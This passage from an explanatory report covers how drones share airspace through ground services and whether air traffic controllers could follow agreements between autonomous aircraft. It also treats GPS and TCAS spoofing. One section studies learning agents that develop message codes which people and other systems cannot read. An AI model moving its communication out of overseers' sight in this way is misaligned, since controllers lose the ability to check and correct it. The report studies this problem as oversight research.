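If both drones kept to their expected times, A would leave the park ten seconds before B arrived. The services still treat the plans as a conflict because either drone could be early or late. Delaying B does little harm, since it waits on the ground without using its battery.

Now suppose A's parcel takes 50 seconds longer to load. A needs a new plan, and B's reservation, now 12:05:10 to 12:06:10, has priority over it. A's new time over the park would be 12:04:50 to 12:05:50, which overlaps with B's reservation. Unless A changes its route or height, it has to wait for B's reservation to end, and its 50-second delay grows to more than two minutes. Shorter time allowances would reduce such delays, but drones would miss their reserved times more often.

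### When a drone leaves its volume

A drone that meets a strong headwind may still be in a volume after its time there has expired. The standard's monitoring service catches such cases by comparing the drone's reported position with its plan. It marks the plan "nonconforming" if the drone is outside its volumes or stops sending positions for too long.

The drone's service then adds a volume covering where the drone might go, even if this overlaps with other flights, and alerts the services with flights nearby. Those services can request the drone's current position, which the standard does not let them do during normal flight. The operators of the nearby flights decide whether to move their drones.

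If the drone gets back to a conflict-free plan in time, the flight continues normally. Otherwise the plan becomes "contingent" and cannot return to normal before it ends. After a complete loss of control, the service may have to reserve all the airspace that the drone could still reach. A drone flying at 15 metres a second with ten minutes of battery left could reach anywhere within 9 kilometres, an area of about 250 square kilometres. A failed control link can also cut off the position reports that other operators need most.

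The standard has a separate service, aggregate conformance monitoring, which checks over many flights whether an operator's drones stay in their volumes often enough. It can reveal that an operator makes its volumes too small, but it does not warn anyone while a drone is outside its volume.

### What North Texas has shown so far

The standard's main test in daily use is the operational evaluation in North Texas, which the FAA and the drone industry began in 2023 as delivery areas started to overlap. Virginia Tech's Mid-Atlantic Aviation Partnership managed the project. Seven drone operators and ANRA took part in the preparations, which included simulations of their daily traffic, according to CANSO's *Wing Simulating Sharing the Dallas Skies* (2024).

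By October 2024, Zipline, Wing, DroneUp and ANRA had letters from the FAA accepting their services as protection against collisions between drones. The US government reported in ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025) that twelve service providers had joined the network by June 2025. The providers govern it through two committees, which the FAA and NASA attend as observers.

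The most detailed results come from Flytrex and Wing, which began sharing airspace in May 2025. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, gives the companies' figures for January and February 2026:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deliveries in two shared areas, Little Elm and Wylie | About 8,000 |
| Days on which both companies flew at the same time | 30 of 31 active days |
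| Overlapping operations per day | More than 10 hours |
| Plans deconflicted | 100% |
| Airspace conflicts | 0 |

These results show that two competitors can run the exchange every day without their staff calling each other. In Wylie, a Wing site is only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area, so their operations did overlap. But traffic was light. Even if all 8,000 deliveries were made within ten hours a day, the two areas together had about 26 an hour. If each flight took ten minutes, only four or five drones would be in the air at once, whereas Sabet's simulations of direct radio had at least 50 in every square kilometre.

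The claim of zero conflicts is also weaker than it sounds. Under the standard, a conflict is an overlap between plans, and the software is designed to reject overlapping plans. The figures omit how many overlaps the software found, how many flights it delayed, how often drones left their volumes and how often a service failed. If the claim means that no drones came dangerously close, 8,000 flights are too few to rule out a rare fault. By a common statistical rule, zero events in 8,000 independent flights is consistent with a true rate as high as one in 2,700 flights.

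ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends heavily on how many drones take part and how often they deviate from their flight plans. If one in ten of the drones that an operator's aircraft might meet is outside the network, even perfect planning leaves about a tenth of the original risk. For a hundredfold reduction, at least 99% of those drones must take part.

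Straying drones are a particular concern because the network began without live conformance alerts, which warn other operators about them. The first deployment had conflict detection and aggregate monitoring, according to *MAAP*, Unmanned Airspace's summary of Virginia Tech's report on the project. In September 2025 the US government still listed live conformance alerts and flight priorities among the capabilities to be added. NASA's *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* derives conditions in which planning alone would not meet safety targets and operators would also need the alerts.

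### What reaches the controller

The North Texas flights stay below 400 feet in airspace where controllers do not separate traffic, so controllers have little need for the drones' plans. The FAA itself wanted to get UTM data on demand and search records of past flights, according to its *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation Operator Consortium Listening Session* (2023), a presentation to the companies. The presentation listed real-time data only as "desired", partly because controllers might use it to follow drone traffic.

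The presentation also described a possible "risk message", which a drone's service would send to controllers if the drone might interfere with an aircraft under ATC. This would do for drones roughly what RA downlink does for airliners, and the message could come earlier. The US government's 2025 paper does not list it among the planned additions.

Under the standard, an alert about a straying drone goes to other services and their operators, so a controller would receive it only through an additional connection. That connection may not be hard to build, because a service can subscribe to plans in an area even if it manages no flights there. An air traffic organisation could run or hire such a service for the airspace around an airport, but it would still have to decide which alerts to show controllers.

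Controllers have more information about drones in controlled airspace, where a pilot needs permission to fly. Small-drone pilots in the US usually get this permission through the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC). Air traffic managers set maximum heights for each part of the map in advance, and the software approves requests within those limits. Controllers can look up where and when a drone has permission to fly, but LAANC does not give them the drone's position. The FAA's air traffic organisation oversees LAANC providers separately from the approval process for UTM services, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*.

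Crewed aircraft mostly do not take part in the exchange. The FAA requires every drone operator, including those using UTM, to have another way to avoid them. GAO met one commercial operator whose staff in an operations centre watch for nearby aircraft on ADS-B In and direct the drones away. Under the standard, an authorised organisation can publish the airspace of a planned crewed flight as a "constraint". Services then pass it to drone operators, who are responsible for following any restriction it imposes.

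### How European controllers can move the boundary

U-space gives controllers in the EU a more direct role. Under Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, each country designates the airspace where U-space operates. Drone operators there need an authorisation from a certified service for each flight. As in North Texas, the services check whether flight plans overlap in space and time, and the first request takes precedence if two flights have equal priority.

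Where U-space lies within controlled airspace, controllers can temporarily reduce the area open to drones when crewed aircraft need the space, a procedure called dynamic airspace reconfiguration. The drone services then change or withdraw any authorisation that no longer fits. A controller can close a strip of airspace for an ambulance helicopter without knowing what the drone services have agreed. In uncontrolled U-space airspace, no controller can do this, so crewed aircraft have to transmit their positions electronically to the drone services.

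Closing airspace takes time because the drones inside must fly out first. A drone in the middle of a strip 2 kilometres wide needs about 67 seconds to leave at 15 metres a second. A helicopter at 120 knots covers more than 4 kilometres in that time, not counting any delay in passing on the order. The method therefore suits traffic that a controller can anticipate by a few minutes. A drone that has lost its control link may not leave at all, so the controller needs to know that the strip is empty before sending a helicopter through it.

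Controllers have probably had few chances to use this power in heavy drone traffic. Autonomy Global's *The Global State of UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* describes frustration in Europe that commercial operations have developed more slowly than in North America.

### Direct radio or ground services

Coordinating through computers on the ground has clear advantages when there is time to plan, but direct radio between aircraft is better suited to changes in the last few seconds.

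| | Direct radio between aircraft (V2V) | Services on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 95% of received messages within 89 milliseconds in Sabet's lightest simulated traffic | Several internet exchanges between services, then a command to the drone |
| Coverage | Equipped aircraft within radio range | Any distance, but only participating operators with a working connection to their drones |
| Failures that affect many aircraft | A crowded or jammed radio channel | Loss of the index, the server that issues digital identities, or the network |
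| Visibility to an overseer | Messages that a nearby receiver picks up or the aircraft record | Plans and logs held by the services |

Delay matters little when B's service has four minutes to move a take-off, but much more when a drone stops unexpectedly in front of another. In Sabet's simulation, drones learned of new obstacles a few seconds sooner with vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication. The standard is not presented as a way to resolve such tactical conflicts.

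A failure on the ground can affect every operator at once. If the index stops working, no service can file a new plan. The standard limits the danger by preventing an operator from activating a flight while its own service is down. Drones already in the air still have separate volumes, but their operators may be unable to agree on changes. The standard allows several synchronised copies of the index, so services can switch to another if one fails. The US government still listed this arrangement as a future addition in September 2025.

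Services also depend on the server that issues their digital identity tokens. The tokens last at most an hour, so a long outage of that server would stop the exchanges even if every other computer worked. The FAA's report on earlier trials, *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023), concluded that the standard should support planning among several services, but that companies still had work to do on availability arbitration, the procedure for establishing whether a service is down.

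Coordination through ground computers is much easier to oversee, because the FAA can ask a known company for a plan and its history. But a plan shows only where a drone should be, and the services do not exchange live positions while flights go normally. An overseer would also need the drone's flight data to check its actual path.

Designers can also combine ground-based and direct coordination. NCTCOG's *OP ROSALYN Live Flight Trials Report* (2024) describes a planned air-taxi corridor that uses ground services for strategic coordination and vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) links for tactical coordination. A controller connected to the ground services could see the original plans, but would miss a change that two aircraft coordinated by radio unless they also reported it to the ground.

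## Could controllers detect and interpret messages between autonomous aircraft?

A ground system could receive most radio messages between autonomous aircraft if its receivers were close enough, and decode them if the message format were public. Telling a controller what the aircraft have agreed, early enough for the controller to act, is harder because two aircraft can reach an agreement in seconds and a busy area could produce dozens of agreements a minute. Some researchers are also training software that develops its own codes, which separately trained versions of the same software cannot reliably read.

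### Receiving the signal

Ground stations already receive transponder signals on 1090 MHz. The curve of the earth sets an outer limit on their range, which engineers estimate with a simple formula:

range in nautical miles = 1.23 × (√aircraft height in feet + √antenna height in feet)

An antenna on a 100-foot mast can receive signals from an airliner at 35,000 feet up to about 242 nautical miles away, and from a drone at 400 feet up to about 37. Hills, buildings and weak transmitters reduce these ranges, but one station can still cover a large area. However, aircraft negotiate little on the transponder frequencies beyond exchanging TCAS II coordination messages, which Helios found hard to receive from the ground. Because the FAA restricts ADS-B Out on drones, they will need another channel to negotiate with other aircraft.

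Sabet tested drone radios with an effective range of roughly 700 to 1,300 metres. Even within that range, only 70–73% of messages arrived. Her radios were all on drones, so reception at street level could be better or worse.

A ground receiver could still track a drone despite these losses, because the drone repeats its beacon ten times a second. Agreements are easier to miss. If a receiver picks up 70% of messages and the drones send each one only once, it will get both the PROPOSE and the COMMIT 49% of the time. Two receivers covering the same spot would raise this to 83% if they missed messages independently, but a building or a crowded channel could make both miss the same message.

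Covering an airport's surroundings would take many receivers. Suppose each receiver covers a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre, and the controller's zone has a radius of 5 nautical miles, or 9.26 kilometres. Dividing the area of the zone by the area of one circle gives the minimum:

(9.26 ÷ 1)² = 85.7, so at least 86 receivers

The result depends heavily on range:

| Radius covered by one receiver (kilometres) | Minimum number of receivers |
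|---|---|
| 0.7 | 175 |
| 1 | 86 |
| 1.3 | 51 |
| 2 | 22 |

A real network would need more receivers, because their circles of coverage have to overlap to leave no gaps. Even the most efficient regular pattern needs about 21% more, or 104 receivers for a radius of 1 kilometre, plus extra ones around the edge. But a controller may not need to cover the whole zone. A helicopter route 10 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide would need only six receivers along its centre line.

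Better antennas would reduce the number of receivers needed. In open air, an antenna that collects four times as much signal doubles the range and cuts the number of receivers to about a quarter. But two drones too far apart to receive each other can transmit at the same moment without interfering with communication between nearby drones. A sensitive receiver on a tall building would pick up both signals and might decode neither. Several narrow-beam antennas, each pointing in a different direction, would reduce this problem, but buildings would still block some signals.

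The aircraft could also report their agreements through their existing links with their operators, which would need no new receivers. If both aircraft reported each agreement, software on the ground could compare the two reports and detect a misunderstanding, perhaps before either aircraft moved. But a drone that had lost its link could not report anything, and a faulty drone might report an agreement it was not following. A few independent receivers near runways and helicopter routes would help check the reports.

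### Decoding the messages

A thousand aircraft each sending ten beacons a second produce 10,000 messages a second. Assuming 300 bytes per message, that is 3 megabytes a second, which an ordinary office internet connection could carry. A person reading one message a second would need almost three hours to read one second's traffic.

A thousand aircraft spread over the whole zone would be fewer than four per square kilometre. Sabet's system worked best at 50 per square kilometre. At that density, the zone would contain about 13,500 aircraft sending 135,000 beacons a second. Computers could still process these, but more of them would fail to reach a receiver because the radio channel would be crowded.

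The ground system needs to know the messages' format to decode them. It also needs the drones' map, because an agreement may refer to a landing pad or a block of airspace by a code. Messages can be authenticated without being encrypted, so a ground receiver could read the agreements that Sabet's drones broadcast. If an operator encrypted its messages, for example to keep customers' addresses private, the ground system would also need the keys.

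A decoded message contains only part of an agreement, so software has to match each COMMIT with its PROPOSE, note when the commitment expires, and remove it if an ABORT or CLEAR arrives. If the receiver misses an ABORT, the controller's screen could still show an agreement that the aircraft have abandoned.

### How quickly aircraft can agree

*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) simulates an aircraft in distress that needs other traffic to make room for its landing. The aircraft plans a path and sends it by data link to a processor, which calculates how the conflicting aircraft should move and sends them advisories. The whole process took 2.6 seconds in one case and about 4 seconds in another. In the slower case, planning, communication and calculating the advisories each took about a second.

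A controller could not approve such an agreement without considerably delaying it. A resolution advisory (RA) downlinked through long-distance radar can take nine seconds to arrive, and the controller then has to read it, understand it and speak. By then, the aircraft in the simulation would already have their advisories.

Informing the controller is more realistic, because the resulting manoeuvre lasts much longer than the exchange. A diversion or change of altitude can take minutes, which could give a controller time to move other traffic out of the way. In this design the processor has the complete solution, so it could send a copy to ATC when it sends the advisories. Drones that negotiate directly with each other have no central computer to do this.

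### What to show the controller

Suppose that each of the thousand aircraft makes an agreement with another aircraft once every ten minutes. There would be 50 agreements a minute, since each involves two aircraft. Suppose also that one agreement in 50 affects an aircraft under ATC, and that the aircraft fail to keep one in 1,000. These rates are invented, but they show how much the choice of display matters:

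| What appears on the screen | Number |
|---|---|
| Every beacon | 600,000 a minute |
| Every agreement | 50 a minute |
| Agreements that affect aircraft under ATC | 1 a minute |
| Agreements that aircraft fail to keep | 3 an hour |

Showing a controller every message is not feasible. Even summarizing every agreement would be too much, because the controller would have just over a second for each one. Most agreements would involve drones that the controller is not separating and has no reason to move.

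Showing only departures from expected behaviour demands the least of the controller, but the software must rarely be wrong. Suppose it detects all three broken agreements among the 3,000 in an hour, but also raises a false alarm for 1% of the others. The controller then gets about 30 false alarms, and only one alert in 11 is real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half the alerts would be real. Alert overload was one reason some centres switched off their displays of resolution advisories.

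The software also needs a useful definition of a departure from normal operations. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) gives a language model weather reports and transcripts of pilots' radio calls at Half Moon Bay Airport in California, which has no control tower. The model must classify the situation as "nominal" or "danger", which its instructions define as anything from a missing position call to an emergency. This cautious definition may suit a research test, but a controller would need to know what kind of problem had occurred and which aircraft were involved.

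EUROCONTROL's experiments with showing resolution advisories to controllers offer some guidance on what an alert should contain. In RADE-2, the display made controllers less likely to instruct an aircraft that was following an advisory, but in RADE-1 it had not helped them understand how the conflict was likely to develop. A simple label can therefore prevent a harmful instruction without helping a controller choose a better one.

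These experiments involved occasional commands to crewed aircraft, so they cannot show how controllers would cope with a steady flow of agreements. But they suggest that an alert such as "agreement broken" would be too brief. The controller would also need to see which aircraft had agreed to yield, until when, and what each aircraft was doing now. An alert such as "Drone B was to wait until 12:04:15; now crossing runway approach" would help the controller see where to look and why it matters.

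A forecast of the controller's work could complement these alerts. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) predicts how many clearances a controller will issue in the next ten minutes, in total and for each aircraft. The model uses data such as each aircraft's altitude, how far it must still climb or descend before leaving the sector, and its distance from other aircraft. A similar model could highlight the few aircraft most likely to need attention. It would need new training data if aircraft began to resolve conflicts that controllers now resolve, because today's clearances would no longer reliably predict future ones.

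It is probably best to show controllers when an aircraft deviates from an agreement in a way that could affect their traffic, and when an agreement would change the path of an aircraft under ATC. Controllers could call up other agreements as needed. The screen should also show where the ground system has lost reception. Otherwise a controller could not tell whether an empty display meant that the aircraft were keeping their agreements or that the receivers had missed the messages.

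### When software learns its own code

All of this assumes that someone has defined what each message means. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents practise a task together and adjust their behaviour to earn a higher score. If they can send signals, they may learn to use them in ways that raise the score, even though no person has given the signals a meaning.

Researchers have simulated air taxis that communicate like this. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Passenger Delivery in Urban Air Mobility* (2022), each aircraft's software converts its observations into a set of numbers. Every aircraft then receives the average of the other aircraft's numbers:

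message to an aircraft = sum of the other aircraft's numbers ÷ number of other aircraft

If two other aircraft produce 0.2 and 0.8, the message is their average, 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if both had produced 0.5. Someone who intercepted only the average could not work out what each aircraft had contributed, even with a full description of the method. The numbers also have no agreed units, unlike an altitude in feet.

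*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Transportation Services* (2023) used the same technique and found that a fleet gave the best service when all its air taxis communicated in this way. But the task was to carry passengers efficiently, so the result is only weak evidence about whether such messages could keep aircraft apart.

Recent work on separation often avoids learned messages. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), drones learn how to avoid each other but share only their identity, location, altitude and speed. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), drones learn to keep 100 metres apart using their neighbours' states, which they receive through Remote ID. A ground station could read the messages in both systems.

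A controller still could not tell from these messages which drone was going to give way, because the learned software on each drone determines that and no message contains the decision. *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026) goes further, with aircraft that exchange no intent, schedules or planned paths. Each acts only on its own state and the relative positions and movements of its neighbours, so there is no agreement for a controller to intercept. A ground system would have to predict the aircraft's behaviour, perhaps by running a copy of their software, and its accuracy would be limited by its data on what each aircraft could detect.

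### Whether anyone else can read a learned code

Learned codes are sometimes easy to understand. In *Learning to cooperate* (2020), agents moving around simple grids developed signals that researchers could interpret as "left", "up" or "upper left room". The map was small and fixed, so the researchers could match each signal to a place or direction.

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, tested whether separately trained systems could read each other's codes. In their simulation, a drone could see which of four sectors contained a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive to the goal without seeing it. At each step the drone could send one of four symbols. The researchers trained the pair 25 times from different random starting points, then combined drones from some runs with vehicles from others.

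| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle from the same training run | 98% |
| Drone and vehicle from different runs | 14% |
| Best hand-written controller, no messages | 24% |

Vehicles that received an unfamiliar code therefore did worse than a simple controller that received no messages at all.

The researchers tried translating between the codes by swapping symbols, which would work if the codes differed only in their labels, for example if one system used A for the northern sector and another used B. Across all 600 combinations, the best translation they could construct left at least 77% of the performance gap. Letting the translation change with the situation made it slightly worse, probably because some situations occurred too rarely to provide enough data.

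A decoder trained to identify the goal's sector from the drone's symbols was right 53.5% of the time for its own training run, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. For other runs it was right only 27.1% of the time, or 41.6% after translation, so always guessing that sector would have been better.

The decoder did only modestly well even on its own run, although the vehicle reached the goal in almost every trial. The code mixed information about the sector with the direction in which the vehicle needed to steer. A controller's system might therefore need to know the receiving aircraft's position, heading and recent messages, as well as the symbol, to work out what the symbol would make the aircraft do.

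The experiment involved two machines and one training method, and it did not test aircraft separation. Its result is still a serious warning for anyone who plans to decode learned messages. If a manufacturer retrained its software from scratch, a decoder built for the old version could fail, and aircraft from two manufacturers might be unable to interpret each other's messages. Updating existing software might preserve more of its message code, but the experiment did not test that.

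Researchers are working on ways to make messages between agents easier to interpret. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that looks for patterns in learned messages, but notes that researchers have not extensively studied how to interpret them. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) instead tries to make agents learn symbols that people can understand. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), codes that agents optimise for efficiency remain opaque to people, which makes errors and malicious behaviour harder to find.

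### Whether a learned code is worth the trouble

Chauhan and Bera also tested a code they had designed themselves, with the same four symbols as the learned code. In the drone and vehicle task, their code succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the learned one. These results give no reason to expect an unreadable code to bring the large safety gain that might make it acceptable.

The difference was much larger when two robot arms had to move a bar together and only one could observe the target. The arms succeeded 94% of the time with the designed code and 56% with the learned code, which was not significantly better than the 49% they achieved without messages. With a code learned by a different method, they succeeded 69% of the time. Since all the codes had the same capacity, the main obstacle was finding a useful code during training.

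Success with learned messages rose to 86% when the receiving arm had already learned to use the designed code, although these systems also had twice as much training in total. Developers might therefore do better to start from a published code than to let software invent one. Someone would still have to check that the software kept the published meanings as it learned.

These tasks suited a designed code because the researchers knew what the sender needed to communicate. A learned code might do better in dense traffic, where engineers cannot easily list every useful message, but this has not been demonstrated. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) found that research had not identified any multi-agent task that learned communication definitely helps. On this evidence, requiring aircraft to use published messages for agreements would sacrifice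 little and make the agreements much easier to check.

Developers could still use machine learning for other parts of the exchange. For instance, software could learn when to ask another aircraft for its plan, while the request and the plan stayed in a fixed format. A controller's system could then read both, but it might not be able to explain why the aircraft asked when it did.

### Language models and plain language

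Language models are another way to make machine communication readable, since they can accept and produce ordinary sentences. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, used one to control small drones in a simulation of Frisco, Texas, though the drones did not send each other sentences. At each step the model received a written description of a drone and the traffic ahead, and chose whether the drone should accelerate, hold its speed or decelerate.

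The researchers trained the model on decisions from hand-written rules, which raised its agreement with those rules from 27% to 88%. They then put ten drones controlled by the model among others that followed the rules directly. In the three test scenarios, between 52% and 77% of the model's drones finished without a near-collision, compared with 5–20% before the extra training. Almost half of the model's drones still failed in the hardest scenario, which is far too many for a system that has to keep aircraft apart.

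The model took about 0.2 seconds to produce a short answer for one drone, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones, so ten would take about two seconds. To save time and memory, the researchers limited answers to ten tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough to give an instruction but not to explain it. Longer answers could include reasons, but the drones would have to wait for them, and a plausible reason would not prove that the model had chosen the action for that reason.

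Plain language is also less precise than a fixed message. "I'll let you go first" does not specify where the yielding aircraft will wait or for how long, whereas a COMMIT with a named pad and an expiry time specifies both. If controllers wanted sentences, ground software could generate them from the fixed message, so the wording on the screen would not affect what the aircraft had agreed.

### Interpreting pilots' radio calls

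Autonomous aircraft will also have to understand people. About 92% of US airports have no control tower, and pilots there coordinate by announcing their positions and intentions on a shared channel called the common traffic advisory frequency (CTAF). For example, a pilot might announce that their aircraft is three miles south and about to join the circuit for runway 8.

*Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Georgia Tech that interprets pilots' radio calls. Speech recognition converts each call to text. A language model then identifies the speaker and assigns the call a label, such as landing on a particular runway or leaving to the north. A prediction model combines this label with the aircraft's recent path to estimate where the aircraft will be in two minutes.

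Identifying the speaker is difficult because a pilot may use a full registration, part of it or only the type of aircraft. The system therefore gives the language model a list of nearby aircraft from ADS-B, with their types and locations. The researchers tested the system on 250 recorded calls, with and without this list and other background information about the airport:

| Measure | Without background information | With background information |
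|---|---|---|
| Words transcribed wrongly | 61% | 34% |
| Speakers identified correctly | 64% | 95% |
| Intentions labelled correctly | 33% | 83% |

The system often identified a call's intention correctly even when it got some of the words wrong, but it gave the wrong intention for about one call in six. An aircraft without ADS-B Out would not appear on the list.

On a week of recordings from Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, the system's predictions had an average error of 0.49 kilometres, compared with 1.39 kilometres for an earlier model that did not use radio calls. In a separate test, the researchers retrained their own model without the intention labels and its error rose by about 0.6 kilometres, which is the most direct evidence that the calls helped.

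These figures overstate how precise the system would be in flight. For each aircraft, the model produced ten possible positions, and the researchers counted only the error of the closest one, but an autonomous aircraft could not know which one that was. Even by this measure, the average error was slightly larger than 1,500 feet (0.46 kilometres), the minimum separation that the researchers cite from proposed standards for flights near airports. Another model, GooDFlight, had smaller reported errors without using radio calls. The researchers suggest that adding the calls could improve it further, but they could not test this because its code was not public.

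The team presented the work at a robotics conference in June 2026. Walsh (2026), in *Autonomous Aircraft Tune In To CTAF*, reports that average error fell from nearly one kilometre to roughly 400 metres. She says the team will next explore whether autonomous aircraft could make their own position reports in the same style. Pilots and anyone on the ground with a suitable radio would then hear an autonomous aircraft's intentions without new equipment.

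Spoken reports would suit a quiet airport better than a dense drone network. If each call lasts four seconds, one frequency can carry at most 15 calls a minute, but the thousand aircraft in the earlier example would make 50 agreements a minute. Autonomous aircraft could use speech for the few intentions that pilots need to hear and exchange the rest as data.

Sangeetha and colleagues also suggest that a similar system could monitor radio calls and aircraft movements together to warn of developing conflicts. That could help at airports without controllers, but the researchers had not yet connected their predictions to an aircraft's controls, and their model worked for only one airport.

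### What is in service

None of these learned codes or language-model systems has a demonstrated role in routine aircraft separation. The learned codes ran in simulations, as did Sharifi and colleagues' drones, and the Georgia Tech team used recordings. The exchanges that aircraft and operators rely on today, including TCAS II coordination and drone route-sharing in North Texas, use formats that engineers defined in advance. A controller's system could read those formats if it received the data. To receive the drone routes, it would need a connection to the operators' services rather than a network of radio receivers.

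## What happens when messages are false, late or missing?

A controller's system could read every message in a published format and still show the traffic incorrectly. Someone may have forged a message, the aircraft may have miscalculated its position, or the message may have arrived too late to use. The crew and the controller may also notice different signs of the same fault. For example, a false aircraft may appear on a cockpit display but not on the controller's screen.

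### Aircraft that do not exist

ADS-B and TCAS II messages carry no proof of who sent them. Each Mode S message includes an error check, but it detects only accidental corruption, and a rogue transmitter can send any aircraft's address. TCAS II interrogates other aircraft before it issues an alert, so a false ADS-B broadcast alone cannot trigger an RA, but a transmitter that also answers the interrogations can.

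On 21 January 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, describing two weaknesses in TCAS II version 7.1 and earlier. The first lets an attacker make fake aircraft appear on cockpit displays and possibly trigger resolution advisories (RAs). The second could let an attacker posing as a ground station switch RAs off on aircraft with older transponders. Airlines can remove the second weakness by upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder, but CISA knew of no fix for the first. It considered attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they require very specific conditions, and nobody had reported one.

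A false aircraft would not always make a crew manoeuvre. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) simulated false traffic against 6,000 flight paths near several airports. In the simulation, 44% of the flights received a resolution advisory (RA) and 37% received a command to climb or descend. The RA rate was lowest at Washington, at 19%.

### The false alerts near Washington

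On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after CISA's advisory, crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport began receiving RAs against an aircraft that nobody could see. The alerts continued for three hours. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs them from radio recordings and broadcasts from the aircraft that received them. Eight aircraft received RAs and two others received only traffic advisories. The RAs told crews to descend, and two pilots reported their height as roughly 1,200 feet. Three crews abandoned their landings.

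The intruder seemed to use an old type of transponder that sends an altitude but no aircraft address. In *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, Hoag and Sirigu of Aireon, which collects ADS-B broadcasts by satellite, found that the intruder always reported 2,300 feet, whatever the height of the approaching aircraft. They ruled out a known fault in which TCAS II mistakes its own aircraft for a threat, because the reported altitude was constant. FAA guidance warns crews about that fault, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026).

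After the FAA briefed congressional staff, U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025) wrote in a letter that the agency had traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had switched on at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for use within certain radio limits, but found that the Secret Service had exceeded them. Senator Ted Cruz said that the Navy had also taken part and had used the same frequency band as TCAS, despite earlier FAA warnings. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's acting head confirmed his account.

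Longo and colleagues go further, arguing that the evidence fits a deliberate injection of false aircraft, perhaps by a counter-drone system designed to scare drones away. Both accounts involve a transmitter on the ground, but they differ on whether it was meant to create false aircraft or did so as a side effect. Public flight data cannot establish intent, and the team's laboratory reproduction shows only that such an injection is possible. But accidental interference is a weak explanation for a signal that reported the same altitude for three hours.

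Controllers' radar showed nothing where the crews reported traffic, and the tower told one crew that it knew of no aircraft between them and the airport. But crews must follow an RA even when a controller disagrees. Longo and colleagues point out that controllers also have no technical means of telling a malfunction from deliberate interference.

Eight of the aircraft broadcast 110 messages about their RAs, most of which included the intruder's apparent distance and direction. The researchers developed software that combines such reports to estimate where a false transmitter is. They ran it on the Washington data only afterwards, but it would have narrowed the source to about 4.3 square kilometres after two encounters, less than an hour into the incident. The method assumes a single transmitter that stays in one place. The work suggests that RA downlink could help identify false alerts from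 a pattern across several flights, as well as warn a controller about one aircraft.

Text clearances have a similar weakness. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that the systems that carry them have weak authentication, so an attacker could send a crew a fraudulent message cancelling their clearance. The controller would have no record of sending it and might discover the problem only when the crew replied or did not act as expected.

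### Real aircraft in the wrong place

Most aircraft that broadcast their position calculate it from satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the aircraft. Jamming drowns out these signals with radio noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position and may give no warning.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, measures how often airliners lose GPS, the American satellite navigation system:

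| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate has doubled since 2021, to about one loss for every 18 flights. Reports of spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 67% for jamming, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*.

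GPS interference varies greatly by region. Latvia recorded 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, then 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 28% fewer than in the same period of 2025. According to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026), the country's aviation authority says the interference does not endanger flights because airliners have other means of navigation. Small drones may not have a backup.

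On 9 November 2026, GPS interference, probably jamming, affected aircraft over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) gives the number of aircraft as about 50, while UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* gives it as about 80. Only seven crews, all approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, reported trouble to controllers, who helped them land.

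GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* reports that spoofing around Dallas in 2022 confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. In May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area, killing all four people on board. The crew had reported losing GPS and asked the controller for headings, and the controller had asked the military to stop jamming. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* reports that investigators have not determined the cause of the crash.

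Authentication does not solve this problem, because a drone signs whatever position its receiver has calculated. If that position is 300 metres off, other drones receive a validly signed message with a 300-metre error.

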